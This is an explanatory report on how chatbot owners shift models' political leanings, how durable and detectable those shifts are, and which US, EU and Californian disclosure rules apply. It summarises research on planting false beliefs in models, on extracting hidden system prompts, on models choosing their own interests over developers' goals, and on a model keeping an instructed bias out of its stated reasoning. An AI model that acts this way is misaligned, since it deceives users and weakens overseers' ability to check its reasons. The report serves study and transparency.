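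Models also differ in the range of views they will express. *POW* (2025) found that this range covered between 1 and 67 per cent of the political space across 27 models, and was generally wider in later ones. A narrow range makes it harder for users to shift the lean an owner has chosen, but it also limits how far the owner can shift the model's views with a prompt. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most guardrails against taking sides were easy to get around, except those of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

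A user's instruction to override a chatbot's default lean normally lasts only until the conversation ends. Memory features change this by storing the user's preferences and past chats. Metaxa and Engler (2026) note in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that OpenAI introduced such a feature in 2024 and that most of its competitors followed. A user who once asked for libertarian answers may keep getting them, while everyone else still gets the owner's lean. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) says that memory and long contexts can also change a model's stated beliefs when the user hasn't asked for a change.

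A source list is harder for a user to override. Asking for a blocked website doesn't add its pages to the search results. The user can paste in an article, and the model's answers may then follow it, but only until the conversation ends.

### Beliefs under challenge

Political opinions often rest on factual claims, such as how many jobs a wage increase would cost. If an owner could make a model hold such a claim firmly, the opinion might also be harder to dislodge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly models hold false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared three ways of implanting 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B:

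- a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written
- a direct edit to the weights that store the fact
- fine-tuning on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

The prompt and the documents both worked in ordinary use. When the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, for example, the models generally used the false temperature. The researchers also tested whether the models would keep the false fact when challenged. In one test, they warned the model that its training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Editing the weights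 directly worked poorly throughout.

The trained beliefs also didn't hold in every context. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Claims that contradicted less of what the model had already learned held up better. An owner could therefore probably implant a disputed estimate of job losses more easily than a claim that minimum wages don't exist. This is only an analogy, because Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say their work doesn't cover value judgements.

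A later experiment made prompts work more like training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the document's fact. When the researchers then put a new fact in the tag, the model often treated it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, it did so 86 per cent of the time after training on 10,000 facts, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The owner of such a model could change its beliefs by editing a line of text. When users objected, however, the model dropped these beliefs more often than beliefs instilled by separate training on each fact.

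### Further training on other data

Companies keep training their models after release, to improve their coding or correct a fault, for instance. This training can weaken a political shift even if nobody intends it to. In Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, the explanation is that pretraining has a lasting pull on the model. They call this elasticity and compare the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data to two springs joined end to end. When further training stretches the pair, the weaker spring gives more:

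size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

"Fit" means how well the model predicts the text in a dataset. If the pretraining corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the fine-tuning set has 10 million, the fit to the fine-tuning set changes a million times as much. The formula assumes the model learned all the data at once, so it leaves out the extra influence of the data learned last. It explains the direction of the change better than it predicts the size.

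One of the two predictions the experiments tested was that moving a model back towards its earlier state is easier than moving it forward. The researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). Training backwards always gave the lower loss. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. But earlier versions may write more predictable answers, which would also lower the loss.

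The test of the other prediction, rebound, is more convincing. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive reviews started out the most positive, but they turned negative faster and ended up more negative than the others. Safe and unsafe conversations gave a similar result. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues didn't measure political views, and their second round of training taught the direct opposite of the first. The effect of a political fine-tune might fade much more slowly if the next round of training were on code.

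*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' political positions during preference training with three algorithms. When training favoured opposition, the proportion of opposing answers on abortion rose by 0.68 with DPO, 0.35 with PPO and only 0.07 with SimPO. On climate change, PPO had a larger effect than DPO. Later preference training can therefore overwrite a political position, but the result depends on the algorithm and the topic as well as the raters' preferences.

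*Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models* (2024) found signs that part of a model's political lean survives later training. It compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in several languages. Much of the bias was the same in both models, and the researchers attribute it to the training data. GPT-4 was also more liberal on abortion in every language, which they attribute to OpenAI's later adjustments. They conclude that those adjustments added a new bias without removing the old one. But they had only the models' answers, so they could not test this by changing the training data.

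Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data, though to study AI behaviour rather than political opinions. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion weights, which differed only in their training data about AI systems. They then gave each model choices such as whether to follow its developers' goals or protect its own. The model trained on ordinary data picked the misaligned option, which served the AI's own interests, in 45 per cent of cases. When invented documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1 per cent of the data, this fell to 9 per cent.

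All the models then had the same fine-tuning and preference training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still picked the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the added documents picked it 9 per cent of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training worked almost as well. Without that system prompt, the final rate was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were present throughout. This suggests an owner may get a lasting effect without paying for a complete new pretraining run.

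The effect lasted in only one direction. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the misaligned share from 45 to 51 per cent at first, but after the later training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. By analogy, a company that pretrains a model on partisan text and then trains it to be even-handed might end up with less of a lean than it expected. The later training in this experiment also wasn't aimed at the behaviour the test measured, so preference training on political answers would probably remove more of a political lean.

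The evidence also doesn't show that a political lean from pretraining is permanent. Feng and colleagues shifted the leanings of already pretrained models by training them further on partisan text, so a new owner can use the same method to change a lean that a previous owner chose.

### When a new model arrives

A shift in a model's weights lasts at most as long as people use those weights. Replacing the model ends the shift unless the company builds it into the next one, and many users won't notice the replacement because the chatbot keeps its name.

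*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tracked 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using 12,606 queries that combined 573 questions about the American election with 22 variations of the prompt. To detect changes, the study converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the model's average answer to the same question.

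The distances drifted gradually, but they also jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump affected only GPT-4o and came when OpenAI moved the model's general API name from its May version to its August version. The other two jumps have no known explanation. The 3 September jump affected several Claude and GPT models. Two competing companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day, so a change in the software the researchers used may have caused it.

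A jump also isn't necessarily political. Before 3 September, when asked about the popular vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said the result was impossible to predict. Afterwards it apologised first and then said much the same thing. The study is good evidence that answers can change abruptly and stay changed, but its distance measure doesn't show whether they moved left or right.

Two newer studies found shifts in opposite directions. *Changing Tunes* put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. *POW* had looked at a longer series of releases and found that most companies' later models were further left. The studies cover different periods and use different tests, so both trends may be real. Both suggest that a new model's politics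 can differ from those of the model it replaces.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested chatbots through their consumer apps instead of the API. Five chatbot configurations rated the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days starting on 13 September 2026. The Claude and Gemini ratings drifted by about half a point over 25 days, which was less than the difference of 0.67 to 0.88 points between different companies' chatbots on any one day.

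Mistral was the exception. After the company moved the account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September, the average distance of Mistral's ratings from zero fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence dropped by about a point. Both stayed lower for the rest of the month. Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral ratings on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out, then returned to normal on the day of the release. An outsider who tested it only during that week could have mistaken this temporary change for a new policy.

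### What an owner can carry over

Replacing a model removes the shift in its weights, but the materials that produced the shift remain. The work needed to reuse them depends on the method.

| Lever | What the company keeps | Work for a new model | Why the effect may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A text file | Testing | The new model may follow the text more or less closely |
| Source list | Sites and ranking weights | Testing | The new model writes different search queries |
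| Fine-tuning | Example answers | A short training run | The same examples move some models much further |
| Rater guidelines | Rules and past comparisons | New preference training, often with a new reward model | The new reward model may have different values |
| Pretraining data | Documents and filters | A full or late-stage pretraining run | The documents may be a smaller share of a larger corpus |

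A LoRA adapter or steering direction from the old model would normally be useless on a newly pretrained model, so the company has to make another from the original texts. Even then the effect may be weaker, as it was when Graham and colleagues used the same economics answers on Gemma-3 instead of GPT-4.1.

A change to one model may not last as long as the policy behind it, or may outlast it. A system prompt that any user can override for one conversation may shape a chatbot's answers for years if the company copies it into every new version. A change in pretraining data can survive fine-tuning but disappear with the next model if the company goes back to its old corpus. A policy lasts as long as someone at the company keeps applying it, and a new chief executive can end it at the next release.

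Reapplying a policy doesn't guarantee the same result either. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less bias than earlier models in the company's own test of political objectivity. GPT-5 also scored well above its predecessor GPT-4.1 on Phan and colleagues' paired prompts, averaging 64.7 per cent for tone and helpfulness, compared with 47.2. But GPT-5.2 fell back to 43.0 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached only 57.2, although OpenAI had not publicly given up its aim of objectivity. Other changes between releases can evidently undo some of a policy's effect, so the company has to measure each new model's lean again.

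A shift occasionally outlasts the policy behind it. If a company has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep using them after the company reverses the policy. The old model may also have written training text for its successors, which could pass on some of its opinions.

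## What outsiders can see of each change

Users can object to a shift in a chatbot's opinions, or switch to a competitor, only if they find out about it. The company's staff can look up what they changed and when, but outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence, which differs for each kind of change.

| Trace | Lever | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | System prompt | Staff; others only if the company publishes the text or users extract it |
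| Cited sources | Source list | Users and API developers see the citations; only staff see the list |
| Guidelines | Rater guidelines | Staff and contracted raters; the public after publication or a leak |
| Data records | Fine-tuning and pretraining data | Staff; researchers if the company releases the data; regulators and the public in summary |
| Changed answers | All of them | Anyone who kept the earlier answers |

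Researchers can rerun an old version of an open-weight model at any time, with any prompt or none, so they don't need to have saved its answers. But the weights don't include a list of the documents used in training.

### Published prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing its prompts in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after Grok's posts about South Africa. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called this a first for a frontier AI company, though Anthropic had been publishing its prompts for nine months. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found no such openness at OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. For models with public weights, the developer's prompt may not be the one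 in use, because whoever hosts the model can choose another, as the institute had noted in July.

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can easily spot edits. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a program that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and records every change. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. A new line about taxes or abortion would be just as easy to spot. Willison has an OpenAI model summarise the changes, because Claude's own prompt might influence how Claude describes them.

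The published text is only part of the prompt, however. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end abusive conversations, it described detailed rules that were not on Anthropic's page and attributed them to blocks of text added for particular features. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this account agrees with Anthropic's.

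xAI's repository has had a different problem, which is that it can fall behind. The line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, never appeared there. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, attributed the gap to xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand, and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Around the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed the last change as six months old. xAI had released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 in the meantime, so the repository could describe their prompts only if the company was still using the old text. The files are also templates, with gaps that software fills in for each conversation, so a reader sees the pattern but not the finished prompt.

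Outsiders cannot directly confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, but they can test it by giving the model that prompt through the API and comparing its answers with those from the app. If the answers differ by more than chance, either the published text is missing something or the app differs in some other way, such as its search tool or exact model version.

### Prompts that users extract

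When a company publishes nothing, users often ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions. Willison did this with ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. He tried several approaches and got the same text each time, which is good evidence that the text was real, because invented text would probably have varied.

Extraction is less reliable when the model resists. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API with no system prompt, and it gave the correct date. The model can't have learned that in training, so OpenAI must have been adding hidden text. When he supplied a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted what seemed to be the full text, which covered the length and format of answers, not politics. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but could not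 confirm it.

Even a convincing extract of a chatbot's system prompt can come from another source. The prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, seemed to be deliberately hidden until Willison learned of two other possible explanations. The website may have failed to display it, or the model may have searched the web and found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4.

### Missing sources

Citations are the easiest trace for an ordinary user to read, but they show only the pages the chatbot used. An outsider can infer from a site's absence that it has been blocked. If a newspaper normally supplies 5 per cent of a chatbot's citations on a subject, the chance that it supplies none of the next 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The true chance is somewhat higher, because citations in the same answer tend to come from similar sites.

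When a newspaper is missing from a chatbot's sources for too long to be chance, the chatbot's owner may have blocked it or lowered its ranking, but the newspaper may also have shut out AI crawlers, as many Japanese publishers have. An outsider can first check whether the newspaper blocks crawlers, because the crawler rules on its website are public.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Every successful shift changes the answers, so before-and-after testing works for every lever. Suppose a chatbot used to agree in 50 per cent of its answers that the minimum wage should rise, and a tester wants to be able to detect an increase to 60 per cent. The number of answers needed from each version is

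n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.5 and 0.6. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of comparisons in which nothing has changed, the usual significance level. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size, called its power. The result is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 385 answers per version.

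| Change in agreement | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,804 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. The Washington Post's test asked each model more than two dozen questions, five times each, and got around 130 answers per model. Repeating a test of that size on a later version would reliably detect a change of about 17 percentage points, but would often miss a 10-point change.

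The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. A tester who asks one question 385 times, each time in a fresh conversation, comes close to meeting that assumption but measures the model's lean on that question only. Asking forty questions ten times each gives a broader measure, but a model tends to repeat itself when it gets the same question again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, the 400 answers give only as much precision as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 108, independent ones. The tester can regain much of the lost precision by putting the same questions to both versions and comparing them question by question.

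Regular monitoring needs a stricter threshold, because someone who runs the test every week for a year should expect two or three false alarms even if the company changes nothing. The tester also has to start before the change. Companies withdraw old models and overwrite old prompts, so an outsider who becomes suspicious afterwards may have nothing to compare the new version with.

### Why a changed answer doesn't identify the lever

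Suppose the test finds that agreement has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. The company could have caused that rise by adding a line to the system prompt, dropping a business newspaper from its search results, or retraining the model under new rater guidelines. It might also have had no political aim, since an update meant to shorten answers could cut the arguments against an increase.

A tester can narrow down the cause of a shift by removing one possible cause at a time. If the shift disappears when search is off, the sources probably contributed to it. If it appears in the app but not through the API, the app's prompt is a likely cause. A shift that appears one afternoon and is gone the next day can't have come from a new pretraining run. The New York Times went further with Grok by asking one model its questions under successive prompts. It could do this only because it had the text of those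 prompts.

These comparisons are reliable only if the tester controls everything the model reads. API users often don't, because the model may also read hidden text, such as GPT-5's or the unseen tokens in Convovo's requests to Grok. A shift that persists without search and under every prompt the tester tries is probably in the weights. But fine-tuning, preference training and pretraining all change the weights, and a company may change all three between two releases, so the tester can't tell from the answers alone which of them caused the shift.

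### Slant that shows only in pairs

Some slants can't be detected from a single answer. If a chatbot adds a warning to 30 per cent of the essays it writes for a higher minimum wage and to 50 per cent of those it writes against one, a reader who gets a warning has no reason to suspect a slant, since warnings are common on both sides. By the formula above, a tester would need 91 essays of each kind to detect the difference reliably.

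Phan and colleagues call this covert political bias, and designed their paired requests to find it. In one example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of Christianity's harms, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to resistance to science, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Either reply might seem reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

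An AI judge checks both replies to such a request against a list of 38 techniques, including selective evidence, loaded wording and a stricter standard of proof for one side, and rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. On a scale where 100 per cent means perfectly matched treatment, the commercial models scored between 25 and 47 per cent. Badly matched topics can't fully explain such low scores, because a small open model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 21 to 62 per cent on the same pairs after the researchers trained it to treat the two sides alike.

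The scale measures the size of the difference in treatment, not its direction. If a chatbot's score fell from 45 to 30 per cent after an update, an outsider could tell that it had become less even-handed, but would have to read its replies to learn which side had gained. The scores also depend on which model does the judging, because models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. The chatbots ranked in the same order with other judges, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

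The test covers only single requests on topics in American and other Western politics. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a chatbot that became less helpful after a user mentioned a political opinion during a long conversation about something else.

### Reasons that the model leaves out

Many chatbots display their reasoning before they answer, and users of xAI's Grok have twice found clues there. In February 2025 they found the instruction about Musk and Trump, and in July they saw Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts. However, the absence of such clues is not evidence that nobody has interfered.

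In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, first released in February 2026, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. They had the model agree or disagree with the propositions of the Political Compass Test while playing a Democrat, a Republican or a radical version of either. In a second round, they also told it to keep the role out of its reasoning.

| Role | Change in agreement, free to mention the role | Change in agreement, told not to mention it |
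|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +6 points | +15 points |
| Republican | +19 points | +23 points |
| Radical Democrat | +11 points | +13 points |
| Radical Republican | +32 points | +39 points |

In the first round, the role appeared in the model's reasoning in 18 to 89 per cent of cases where it had changed the answer, depending on the role. In the second round, it never appeared, although the roles changed the answers at least as much, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign of their influence.

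The experiment is small, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. On 62 propositions, a change of 15 points is about nine answers, and the effect of the radical Democrat role didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The test contains propositions from both sides and every role made the model agree more often, so the figures don't measure a shift to the left or right. The results show that a political instruction can affect a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasons, but not how often this happens in current chatbots.

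Models differ in how much they disclose without being instructed to. The same researchers tested one race-related factor, which Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers and GPT-4.1 in 6 per cent. A chatbot that mentions a sensitive subject more often in its reasoning may therefore be more open rather than more biased.

Outsiders can compare a chatbot's decisions instead of relying on its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues change one detail of a request, such as an applicant's religion, and check whether the decision changes and whether the model's reasoning gives that detail as a reason. To test the method, they put 20 biases about loan applicants, each in both directions, into the system prompt of an open model and instructed it to keep them secret. The method detected 34 of the 40 resulting cases. It can find only biases that a person or another model has suggested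 testing, but it requires no access to the company, and the main study of seven models on three tasks cost about $5,000.

### Guidelines and training records

Rater guidelines are harder to infer from outside, because the raters' choices affect the answers only through further training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles behind theirs, while xAI's became known through leaks. A company that employs hundreds of human raters has to show them its rules, and some may talk to the press. With AI raters, fewer people see the rules, so such leaks will probably become rarer.

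Companies disclose even less about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they make public, found in 2025 that developers still scored poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains. Among the six companies the index covered every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

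Without records of the pretraining data, researchers have to look for text that a model has memorised, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. Memorised text can show that the model was trained on a certain kind of material, but not how much of it, or whether anyone chose it for its politics. OLMo 2 is one of the few models whose pretraining data is public.

### What the disclosure rules reach

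Laws could open some of these records. The American rule that deals most directly with political slant covers only what the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order of July 2025, bars agencies from buying a language model whose developer intentionally built partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the visibility requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights.

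That wording applies to both left-wing and right-wing judgments. But the only ideology the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and its three examples of faulty models all concern race, sex or gender. Agencies may therefore look harder for a leftward slant than a rightward one.

The budget office's instructions to agencies, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), set two levels of disclosure. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. None of these has to contain the system prompt. If an agency decides it needs more, it may also request:

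- the system prompt and the types of output that filters block
- training measures that affect factual accuracy
- results of bias tests, with paired political prompts as the suggested example
- features that make the model cite its sources
- any prompts, filters or fine-tuning added by a reseller.

This second list covers most of the methods, though it doesn't mention rater guidelines by name. The vendor gives the documents to the agency, not the public. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model. The instructions exempt national security systems and expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

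The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a broader approach. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from 1 July, argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its system's answers away from what they reasonably expect. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), this includes steering towards undisclosed ideological aims. The theory could apply to any method of steering, because it concerns only the answers. In an investigation, the agency can also demand internal documents, such as rater guidelines, that other outsiders could not get.

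A company could avoid the charge by disclosing its aims. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the disclosure as clear, prominent and persistent. A notice that a chatbot favours free markets might fit that description, but it wouldn't reveal whether the preference came from the prompt or the training data.

The FTC's proposal has a political purpose of its own. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) explains that an executive order had directed the agency to say when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC named Colorado's AI law as its example. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies could break federal law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to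 Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama object that the government may not act as the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the plan to the agency's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising to children, after which Congress cut back its powers.

The objection about truth is strongest for questions like the minimum wage, where the agency would have to decide which answer consumers reasonably expect even though economists disagree. The objection is weaker when an owner advertises a chatbot as neutral but secretly instructs it to favour one party, because the advertising is then deceptive.

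Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, and any use of licensed, user or synthetic data. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

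California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a similar public summary from developers of generative AI. They must list the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning.

Both summaries could expose a large change, such as the removal of a major newspaper from the corpus, but probably not a small one. They describe sources and categories, not individual documents, so 200 slanted economics answers could fall under a general entry for synthetic data. They also don't show how a company ranked two answers in preference training, or how often it repeated a favoured source.

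The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign its safety chapter commit to reporting to the EU's AI Office the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. A regulator may therefore be able to read a prompt that users can't.

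| Rule | Levers it reaches | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| US procurement order and budget-office instructions | System prompt, filters, resellers' fine-tuning and some training measures, mostly at the agency's request | Federal agencies |
| FTC's proposed statement | Any lever, through its effect on answers | The FTC in an investigation; users if the company discloses its aims |
| EU training-data summary | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | The public |
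| California's training-data law | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | The public |
| EU code of practice | System prompt and the principles behind the rater guidelines | The AI Office |

None of these rules requires a company to publish the list of websites its chatbot may search. The two training-data laws don't apply to pages that a model reads only during a conversation. A federal agency can ask for citations, but it isn't specifically instructed to ask which sites the company has excluded.
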